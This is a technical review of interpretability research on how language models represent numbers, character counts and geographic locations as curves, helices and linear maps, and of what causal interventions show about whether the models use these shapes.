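Nikankin and colleagues found that in the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. In Pythia, neurons for the relevant patterns were already important at the earliest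 training stage they examined. On their project page, they say this makes a separate algorithm "unlikely".

For single neurons, the two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 also responds to one position on the period-10 dial. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could be responding to the straight component or the period-100 circle. If a neuron's input rises and falls with a period of 10, its output after the nonlinear curve may be large for a few last digits and near zero for the others. The matching procedure would count such a neuron as a heuristic, so we can't tell from the 91% figure whether the neurons are independent rules or parts of one dial.

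The accounts differ more in what they imply about groups of neurons. If the rules are independent, their outputs need not fit together. On the Clock account, neurons with the same period should cover different parts of a dial, and their outputs should combine to give the position of the sum. Feucht and colleagues found roughly this pattern among the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which favours the Clock account, at least in that layer.

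But Fourier components are probably only part of how models add. Nikankin and colleagues take this view, and the helix's poor results on multiplication and division support it. Their experiments also covered four operations and numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, well beyond the range in which anyone has fitted the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves note that some of the neurons found in Llama 3 8B look unlike those in GPT-J. For two-digit addition, models seem most likely to combine periodic information about the last digit with rougher information about size, which counts as an algorithm only if the term allows for that much irregularity.

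### Does the shape belong to the sum?

The study by Kumar and colleagues, which checks whether a shape really belongs to the concept in question, covers the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark's. The researchers examined five layers of each model at the final "=" token, for both addition and multiplication, and applied four tests in order:

1. **Decodability:** the average activation has to vary with the concept more than it does after shuffling the labels.
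2. **Shape:** one of six named shapes has to fit much better than a smooth cubic curve, with at least about 150 times as much statistical evidence in its favour.
3. **Ownership:** the researchers remove the directions that represent a list of related concepts and fit the shape again. The concept owns the shape only if the shape's advantage over the cubic curve grows. Otherwise the concept has inherited it.
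4. **Causal use:** removing the shape's directions has to change the logit of the right answer by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions does.

In the second test, the best fit was nearly always a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes as the number grows, and a torus is a doughnut-shaped surface that combines two circles with different periods. The ribbon was best in 1,208 of 1,457 fits and the torus in 230. One of these two shapes was also best in all 338 comparisons with the strongest support.

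This refines the helix claim more than it contradicts it, because a ribbon with a constant radius is a helix. The comparison included only a one-circle helix, not the four-circle version that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, so it does not show that the ribbon fits better than their formula.

More surprisingly, 81% of the 1,330 cases that reached the ownership test had inherited their shape. For some concepts, though, this outcome follows from the arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21. Whenever the answer ends in 1, that product is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for "ends in 1" is a weighted average of the activations for those three products. Removing every direction that distinguishes the products therefore also removes every direction that could distinguish the final digits, so the final digit can't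 have a shape of its own.

The results closely match this reasoning. The answer's digits and the carries owned none of their 217 shapes. All 253 owned shapes belonged to other concepts, such as the original numbers, their digits, the partial products and the sum.

An inherited shape can still matter to the computation. Removing the shape's directions clearly affected the answer in 42% of the inherited cases and 41% of the owned ones. Under the Clock account, we would also expect the last digit of a sum to have an inherited shape. If a model has a helix for 85, its period-10 circle already gives the 5, so the model needs no separate circle for the last digit.

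The count of 46 cases that passed all four tests therefore doesn't measure how often models compute with a helix, because a shape that a model uses would still fail if the concept had inherited that shape. The 46 cases also aren't independent, because Kumar and colleagues tested each concept under three ways of preprocessing the activations. The cases come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and only five of those combinations passed under all three preprocessing methods.

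The study weakens the common inference that a model uses a quantity at the last token if a helix fits that quantity well and removing the helix lowers accuracy. The model may be using a different quantity that shares the same directions. The study doesn't test the helices at the tokens for a and b, where Kantamneni and Tegmark have their strongest evidence.

It also adds to the doubts about Llama. Kumar and colleagues removed either all the directions a probe had found for a concept or only those that the fitted shape occupies. The table shows how much accuracy on addition fell in each case, averaged across the concepts.

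| Model | All the probe's directions removed | Only the shape's directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Pythia 6.9B | 15.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |

In GPT-J, the shapes account for most of the effect of the probe's directions. In Llama, both effects are small, and the shapes account for only about a third of the total. Llama may store other copies of the same information, or it may rely more on something these shapes don't capture. Kumar and colleagues did not move activations along the curves, so even the large effect in GPT-J doesn't show that the model adds by rotating them.

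## When does a model compute with the curve, and when with a straight line?

Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, some of its attention heads rotate one curve against another to measure how much room is left. Nobody has yet isolated a comparable step in which a language model would combine two number helices into a sum. A model can also leave a curve unused. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The number activations are visibly curved, but changing them along a single straight direction usually changed the answer.

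### "Tin" fits, "aluminum" doesn't

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to recognise when the line is full, although the input gives neither the width nor the number of characters in each token. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts has a 50-character limit and stops after 42 characters of a line, just before the name of element 13. Adding "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the next word is the name of element 50 instead, "tin" brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

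The researchers also took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The average activations for different character counts lie on the twisting curve in six dimensions described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found this curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that covers several layers at once. Ten of its features respond to the character count. One is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

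### Why a rippled curve beats a line

If the model stored the character count along a straight line, with neighbouring counts far enough apart to survive noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which leaves mainly their direction. As a point moves along a straight line, its direction from the origin can turn by at most 180°, or about 1.2° per character on average over the 149 steps from 1 to 150. A curve that winds through several dimensions can turn much further in total, so it can keep neighbouring counts further apart.

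Gurnee and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate the compromise between a line and a separate dimension for every count. They start with points on a ring, each represented by a 150-dimensional vector that is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to the rest. They then keep only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities. As the distance between two points on the ring grows, their similarity now falls below zero, rises again, and continues in waves. Plotted in three dimensions, the curve through the points ripples.

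Claude's count vectors show the same ripples, as did a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others. The toy model and the simulation explain why a compressed curve would ripple. But regularities in the training text can also produce ripples, so they are not evidence that Claude uses the curve.

### Rotating one curve against another

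Claude represents the line width at the line-break token, on a second curve, and the character count at the current token. Attention has to compare them, because only attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

Here x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at the earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are matrices the head learned in training. The higher the score, the more strongly the head attends to the earlier token, which means it copies more information from there.

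Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each possible count and each possible width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the direction for each count was closest to the direction for the same width, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. When they applied the matrices of one of the heads involved, the similarity rose to nearly 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

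A single head could not do this with two straight lines. If i is the count and k is the width, the score would essentially be i × k. A line with 40 of 50 characters filled would score 2,000, and a line with 100 of 150 filled would score 15,000, although the second has far more room left. On an idealised circle, where the angle θ grows in proportion to the number, a head that rotates by φ gives the score

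cos(θᵢ + φ − θₖ)

This depends only on the difference between the count and the width, so it peaks at the same number of remaining characters whatever the width.

One such head gives nearly the same output for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. Claude has several of these heads, each with a different offset. Their combined output is a curve in two dimensions, on which 5 and 17 lie at different points.

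The count curve is a sum of simpler pieces. Five attention heads in the first layer each write along a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Estimating the character count from these five heads gives an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the R² to 0.97.

### From a curve to a flat boundary

The model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues examined this step about 90% of the way through the network, for lengths from 1 to 15 characters. The average activations for the remaining space and for the word length form two curves that lie in perpendicular subspaces and bend only moderately. Adding one vector from each curve gives a point for every combination of space and length, and a plane separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

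On real text, this plane distinguished line breaks from other next tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues think the full decision must be more complicated, partly because a word can consist of several tokens.

### What the interventions changed

Besides removing the count's subspace, the researchers edited the count directly. Near the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the count curve. A similar edit in the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters also changed the prediction.

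Like the weekday swaps, these edits test the subspace rather than the curve. The attention heads are better evidence for the curve because they match each count to a slightly larger width across the whole range.

Another test changed only the text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly related to code, had a large one. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This links the heads to the model's behaviour without forcing the activations into an artificial state.

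### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the count curve in several families of open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variation in top three components |
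|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 (layer 11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 (layer 5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 (layer 6) | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 (layer 6) | 78.8% |

Pythia 410M does far better than the largest GPT-2, so model size doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more. They also found SAE features that respond to limited ranges of the count, as in Claude. But the probes worked best at later layers than they did in Claude, and three dimensions captured most of the variation.

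However, they did not change any activations to test whether the models use the curve. Because every line had the same width, they also couldn't distinguish characters used from characters remaining. The curve makes about one turn over the length of a line, a shape that principal component analysis can produce from any smoothly varying data.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar rotations in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 4B. In Qwen3 4B, some attention heads strongly rearranged the points for levels of code indentation but kept them in order. The heads rearranged the points for the number of digits in a number just as strongly, but lost the order. The Gemma models rearranged both sets of points much less. The study did not test whether these rearrangements affected the models' output.

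Some causal evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained a small set of added weights to bring the model's representations of character count closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error in line-break position fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct output reduced it to 4.6.

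Training towards the curve improves behaviour, but a cleaner curve may not be the cause. Todd and colleagues trained the model on month arithmetic in the same way, using the small circles for ordinary numbers, and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed most. Training must therefore have changed something outside the circles that improved accuracy.

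### Finding the larger of two numbers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly completes "The maximum of 99 and 61 is" for every pair of different two-digit numbers. To find out how, Hindupur and colleagues copied parts of its activations between prompts, for example part of the activation for 99 from the pair (99, 61) into the pair (12, 61). If that part represents the size of the first number, the model should now treat the first number as the larger one. It usually did, and answered 12 rather than 61 or 99. The model apparently identifies which position holds the larger number and then outputs the number in that position.

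In layer 13, the activations for different numbers form a curve, but distributed alignment search (DAS) found a single direction, u, that was enough for this swap. Changing the activation only along u gave the predicted answer in 94% of cases. All other directions, including those that give the curve its bend, kept their values for 12, so the model doesn't seem to need the bend for this comparison.

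The comparison then proceeds in four steps:

1. In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the token of the second number. It attends to the first number regardless of its value.
2. The residual stream adds the copied size to the size of the second number. With y₁ and y₂ as the two numbers, the result is f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂, where f₁ and f₂ generally increase with the number. The directions v₁ and v₂ are almost perpendicular, so each pair of numbers has its own point on a plane.
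3. Neurons in layer 14's MLP respond to parts of this plane. Some detect a range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers within a range.
4. Neurons in layer 15's MLP combine these local results. Their output is positive if the second number is larger and negative otherwise, and they write the answer along a single direction.

Because the numbers enter as a sum, separating the two possible answers doesn't require the curve's bend. If f₁ and f₂ are the same increasing function, the first number is larger exactly when the point's first coordinate is larger than its second. The boundary between the answers is then a straight diagonal line, even if the numbers are unevenly spaced along each direction.

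The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, judged by the first digit of the answer. The columns separate prompts that differ in their first number from prompts that differ in their second.

| What the researchers swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7% | – |
| Direction u at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | – |
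| Direction v₁, in the copying head's output | 46% | 0% |
| Direction v₂, layer 13 | 0% | 79% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81% | 95% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

The first two rows need careful interpretation because changing one direction had a far larger effect than changing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe this as a warning sign for directions found by DAS. However, a second training run found almost the same direction, so u isn't an accident of fitting. The evidence for the plane is stronger, since swapping the plane worked almost as well as swapping the whole activation. Also, v₂ is an ordinary principal component, which the researchers did not train to change the answer.

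The neurons provide further support. Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 neurons in the two MLP layers by their estimated effect on the answer, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both times. When they held these 12 at their original values, swapping the plane changed the answer much less often.

These experiments show that the straight directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model needs them. Hindupur and colleagues note that the model may have other ways to compute the answer. With three numbers, they found a similar process, in which the model marks whether each number is the largest so far. The evidence for this process is weaker, because many of the swaps shifted the logits without changing the answer.

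The experiments also left out close comparisons. The numbers in each pair had different first digits and were more than 10 apart, so no swap tested a pair such as 41 and 47, where the answer depends on the last digit. The model also gets those pairs right, and it could do so using a circular representation of the last digit.

The account may not extend to quantities with units either. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were much less accurate when the quantities were close. For close pairs of metric lengths in Qwen3 4B, the true difference accounted for only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together accounted for 76%. A model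 that first converted both lengths to a common scale should not show this pattern.

### Which features of a task might decide?

A model can therefore need a curve's bend for one computation but not for another. No study has tested both kinds of computation on the same quantity in the same model, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

One likely factor is whether the task needs an exact value or only the order of the numbers. The line-breaking heads have to respond when a certain number of characters remains, and addition has to produce one exact sum. Finding the larger number only requires a representation that increases with the number.

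Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a mathematical reason why pure comparison favours a line. Suppose a model ranks N items by their positions along a fixed direction w, and neighbouring items must be at least γ apart. Training often includes weight decay, which favours short vectors. Any component perpendicular to w makes a vector longer without helping the comparison, so the shortest solution places item i, counting from 0, at

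hᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2) w

Small transformers that Singh trained only on neighbouring pairs came close to placing all the items on one line. With 15 items, position along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with true rank.

A general language model uses its representations of numbers for many tasks besides comparison, which could explain why Qwen represents numbers on a curve even though comparison doesn't require one. For each task, the model could then use only the directions that task requires.

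Where the model combines the two quantities probably matters as well. In line breaking, the count and the width are at different tokens, and an attention score multiplies them. If each were represented along one straight direction, their product couldn't show how much room is left. In number comparison, the head first copies one number to the other's token, where the model can add the two representations and apply a nearly straight boundary.

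The last step of line breaking supports this explanation. In that step, the remaining space and the word length are at the same token, their curves bend only moderately, and a plane separates the two outcomes. This looks much more like Qwen's number comparison than the earlier step in Claude, so the contrast isn't simply a difference between the two models. The range of values may also contribute, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, because distinguishing 15 lengths requires less curvature than distinguishing 150 counts.

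The shape of a representation alone is a poor guide to where a model compares quantities. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B space numbers roughly logarithmically, most clearly in the later layers. But shifting activations along a direction for size affected comparisons mainly in early layers, where it had 4.1 times the effect of a shift along a random direction, compared with 1.2 times in later layers. Both models also spaced durations and distances logarithmically but did no better than chance when asked to compare them. The later layers may still contribute to comparisons, because a shift along one straight direction could miss a computation that uses the curve.

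The two main studies also used different interventions. Gurnee and colleagues changed six dimensions at once and did not report whether changing one was enough. A fairer test would give Llama 3.1 8B addition and comparison prompts with the same numbers, and change its activations only along a direction for size. If the inference is right, this should often change which number the model outputs as the larger, but should not reliably produce the correct last digit of the new sum.

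## How were maps of places found, and does the model use them?

The activations of Llama-2 70B, a language model trained only on text, contain enough information about places to produce a recognisable map of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the model tens of thousands of place names and used linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Unlike the weekday ring, this map appeared only after the researchers had trained the probes on the known coordinates of many of the places.

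There is also less causal evidence for the world map than for the rings and helices. No published experiment seems to have shown that moving a city on a language model's internal map makes the model answer as though the city were somewhere else.

### From names to coordinates

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared the representations of city and country names with real geography. They concluded that models generally encode only "limited geographic information", though larger models did best. Their largest model had 345 million parameters, compared with 70 billion in the largest Llama-2.

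Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places: 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world list contains cities, natural features such as lakes, and structures such as cathedrals, and leaves out places whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. The New York list includes schools, churches and public housing. They ran every name through several Llama-2 and Pythia models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer.

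They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is the activation for one place, and the matching row of Y is its latitude and longitude. The two columns of Ŵ are directions in activation space, one for latitude and one for longitude. An activation in Llama-2 70B has 8,192 numbers, so the probe could easily overfit without the penalty. Cross-validation on the training places determined the penalty's strength, λ.

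The table shows R² on places not used to train the probes, for activations about 60% of the way through the model's layers. The non-linear probe is a neural network with 256 hidden neurons.

| Model and probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2 70B, linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2 70B, non-linear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

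With an R² of 0.911, the probe's typical error is still about 30% of the places' spread. That is accurate enough to tell continents apart, but it locates individual cities only roughly. For New York, the typical error is about 80% of the spread, so the map of the city is poor. The non-linear probe did little better than the linear one, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents location linearly, or at least in a way that a linear probe can read.

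The probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They worked much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, perhaps because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little or no difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whenever the name appears. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes clearly worse.

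### Two straight axes

The map is a projection onto two directions that the probe found by fitting known coordinates. PCA put the days in calendar order without labels, but it would not have produced this map. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several principal components mostly separate types of place, such as cities from buildings.

When the researchers limited the probes to the top few components, the probes needed far fewer components to order places accurately from south to north and from west to east than to predict their exact coordinates. They infer that location accounts for enough variation to appear in the top dozen or so components, and that the probes need the additional components to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees.

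*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result with a method that has far less freedom than a probe. It uses only a few example pairs of places at opposite ends of the latitude or longitude range. The method subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, adds up the differences to get an axis, and scores every other place by its cosine similarity to that axis. With two pairs per axis, the scores correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. Two pairs are too few for the method to learn every country's position from them. However, the vectors came from text-embedding-004, a Google model that outputs one vector for a whole text, so the result doesn't directly concern the activations of a model that generates text.

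The map differs from the other shapes in how its dimensions fit together. A weekday needs both coordinates of its ring, because one coordinate alone confuses days on opposite sides. Latitude is meaningful without longitude, and each has its own straight direction. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, the map is close to separable. (It isn't perfectly so, because the shapes of the continents make some combinations of latitude and longitude more common than others.)

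### A map or a list of countries?

A probe could produce a good world map even if the model stored no coordinates. For example, the model might have a separate direction for each country, active whenever a place is in that country. The probe could then learn France's latitude as its weight for the France direction, Japan's latitude as its weight for the Japan direction, and so on. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and all the geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

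With 8,192 dimensions, a probe can place about 200 countries anywhere on the map. The scrambled weekday ring is a smaller example of the same problem.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection themselves and tested it by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. If that country had its own direction, unrelated to anything else, the probe would give the direction no weight and place all the country's cities near the middle of the remaining data. They did the same with American states and New York boroughs.

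They measured the results by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the errors for Llama-2 70B:

| Map | Area included in training | Area left out |
|---|---|---|
| World, by country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States, by state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City, by borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

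When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the error for places there more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe generally placed them in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something like coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

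The result rules out a model that has only unrelated country features, but not one that also has broader features. If a model marks places as European, Mediterranean or French-speaking, a probe trained without any French cities can still move Lyon towards Europe, because it was fitted to places in Belgium and Italy that share those features. A model could learn such features from ordinary text, since Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this kind of geometry to patterns in how often words occur together.

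Country features can't produce the map of the United States, but state and regional features could produce much of it. Real coordinates should matter most at the finest scale, where there are few named regions to use instead. The evidence is weakest at that scale, because the New York probes did little better than chance on a borough left out of their training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole types of place when training the probe, and the average error for those types on the world map rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. So the probe relies largely on information shared across types of place, such as cities and natural landmarks. They guess that the model has a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones, which would be something between coordinates and membership features.

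### Space neurons

To find out whether the model uses location, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" that track location across every type of place in their lists, and they consider these very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" switched off two space neurons in Llama-2 7B, one at a time, and listed for each the ten contexts in which next-token prediction worsened most. For one neuron, all ten were about climate, and most called for the Köppen code for a type of tropical climate. For the other, all ten were about Europe, and in half of them the correct next token was "Europe".

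These neurons affect predictions about geography, but the test can't distinguish coordinates from broad regional features. A feature for tropical climates or for Europe would have the same effects and would also correlate with latitude or longitude. The ten worst contexts also don't show how much the neurons matter on average.

The researchers steered the model's output with a neuron for time but report no such experiment for space. They gave the model prompts saying that a certain song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade in all three examples. They used nine random neurons as a comparison.

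### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Two months later, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to edit locations directly. They worked with two much smaller models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). After training probes to predict a city's coordinates, they changed the city's activation in small steps:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ∂L/∂hₜ

Here L is the error between the location the probe reads and a target location. If the target is the city's true location, each step makes the internal location more accurate, and reversing the step's sign makes it less accurate.

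One study trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited the city's location in the model's activations. Making the location more accurate improved the classifier's performance, moving it further from the true location made performance worse, and random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo's location towards Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered them for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

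The classifier isn't part of the language model, so the more important experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The researchers gave it prompts of the form "(city) is located in the country of", edited the activation at the city's last token in layer 12, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from the true location |
|---|---|---|
| Right country predicted | +0.2 points | −50 points |
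| Right country among the top five | +0.4 points | −70 points |
| Logit of the right country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that making the coordinates more accurate hardly helped because the model was already close to the best it could do. But moving the coordinates away from the true location lowered accuracy by 50 points, to near zero, so the model had started at only about 50%. If it used its internal map to work out the country, correcting the map should have fixed more of its mistakes.

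The large fall is easier to produce, because moving an activation eighty steps away from the right answer may push it far outside its usual range. That can ruin a prediction whether or not the model normally uses coordinates there. The researchers made a comparison with random changes of the same size for the classifier, but they do not report one for the next-word test.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for weekdays and numbers, where moving an activation to a new point on the ring or helix shifted the output towards the answer for that point.

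Whether the model uses these structures affects whether we can call them maps. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that a resemblance between activations and the world isn't enough for representation, because such resemblances are everywhere. The model also has to use the resemblance in a way that explains its success at some task. Williams adds that a model's states may match one structure only because they match a second, similar structure, which may explain the behaviour better. For maps of places, an obvious candidate for the second structure is which country or region each place belongs to.

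To test whether a large model uses coordinates or membership features, researchers could change only a city's latitude in the model's activations, leave its country and regional features alone, and ask which of two cities is further north. The answer should change if the model uses coordinates, but not if it relies on membership features.

### Scenes described in the prompt

Most later interventions on spatial representations use layouts described in the prompt. They show what steering a spatial representation can look like, but they don't test whether a model has stored real-world locations, such as where Paris is.

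Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found directions in its activations for six spatial relations, added one of them to the activation at the last token, and asked the model where the object was. The model named the intended relation in 74.3% of cases overall. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". Because the change came just before the answer, it may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the cup is.

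Edits in the middle layers avoid some of this difficulty. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on three kinds of puzzle: working out relations between objects, keeping track of which way someone is facing, and following a list of movements to a final position. In the movement puzzles, patching in activations for a different position shifted the answers towards that position, most strongly in layers 14 to 18. Removing the most important spatial features identified by a sparse autoencoder lowered accuracy on these puzzles by 14.5%.

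But the models don't seem to have one general-purpose spatial map. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between the three kinds of puzzle. Even the best probes for position had an R² of less than 0.5, and those for facing direction found essentially nothing.

### Models trained on streets or coordinates

The best causal evidence for an internal map of a real place comes from a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan rather than ordinary text. Each walk was written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined this model, which Vafa and colleagues had built in 2024. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed a street map from the model's outputs, and it was so tangled that they concluded the model was far from having learned the real map.

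Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the same model. They identified a direction in the model's activations for each of 4,516 intersections and used these directions to shift the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then reached the destination in at least one test situation. The model also has a ring that represents the compass direction to the destination. When they set the ring to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18°. When they removed the ring, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

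They found that interference caused the illegal turns that had misled Vafa and colleagues. The directions that represent intersections overlap in superposition, so on unusually long routes the model sometimes confuses one intersection with another and navigates badly, even with a good map.

The directions that represent intersections in this map need 244 dimensions to cover 90% of their variation, whereas a flat map needs only two. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions, and their distance on the real map matters less. The model was trained to predict turns, and the possible turns at an intersection are more useful for that than its latitude and longitude.

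*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that a model's map depends strongly on its training task. Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only code numbers for the cities, never names or coordinates. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes in the activations, and training on compass directions produced scattered fragments. Linear probes could still recover coordinates from most of these models, so similar probe maps can come from very different activations. Unlike the other models, one trained on all seven types of question had a world map that PCA showed without any labels.

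Even that model didn't always use the same map across tasks. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the model further on questions about them. After training on questions about angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after training on questions about distances, it could use them only for distances.

### Flat map or globe?

On a flat world map, Fiji and Hawaii are at opposite edges, although they are relatively close together in the Pacific. A model that represented longitude as a ring would keep them close. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes to output longitude as an ordinary number, so we can't tell from the probes whether a model represents longitude as a line or a ring.

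A linear probe could predict longitude well even if the model represented it as a circle, so high probe scores don't show whether the feature is straight or circular. If places were spread evenly around the globe, a linear probe reading longitude from a perfect ring could reach an R² of at most 6/π², or about 0.61. But few places lie in the roughly 85° of ocean between eastern Australia and California. With a gap of that size and an even spread elsewhere, the maximum rises to about 0.90.

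Chen and colleagues changed the way they scored their probes. Ordinary squared error treats longitudes of 179° east and 179° west as 358° apart, although on the equator they are only about 220 km apart. Chen and colleagues used distance over the Earth's surface instead:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. For GPT-Neo, probes trained this way produced a cleaner map, with China and Japan no longer mixed together. But only the probe is trained with the spherical distance, so a better map doesn't show that the activations themselves form a sphere.

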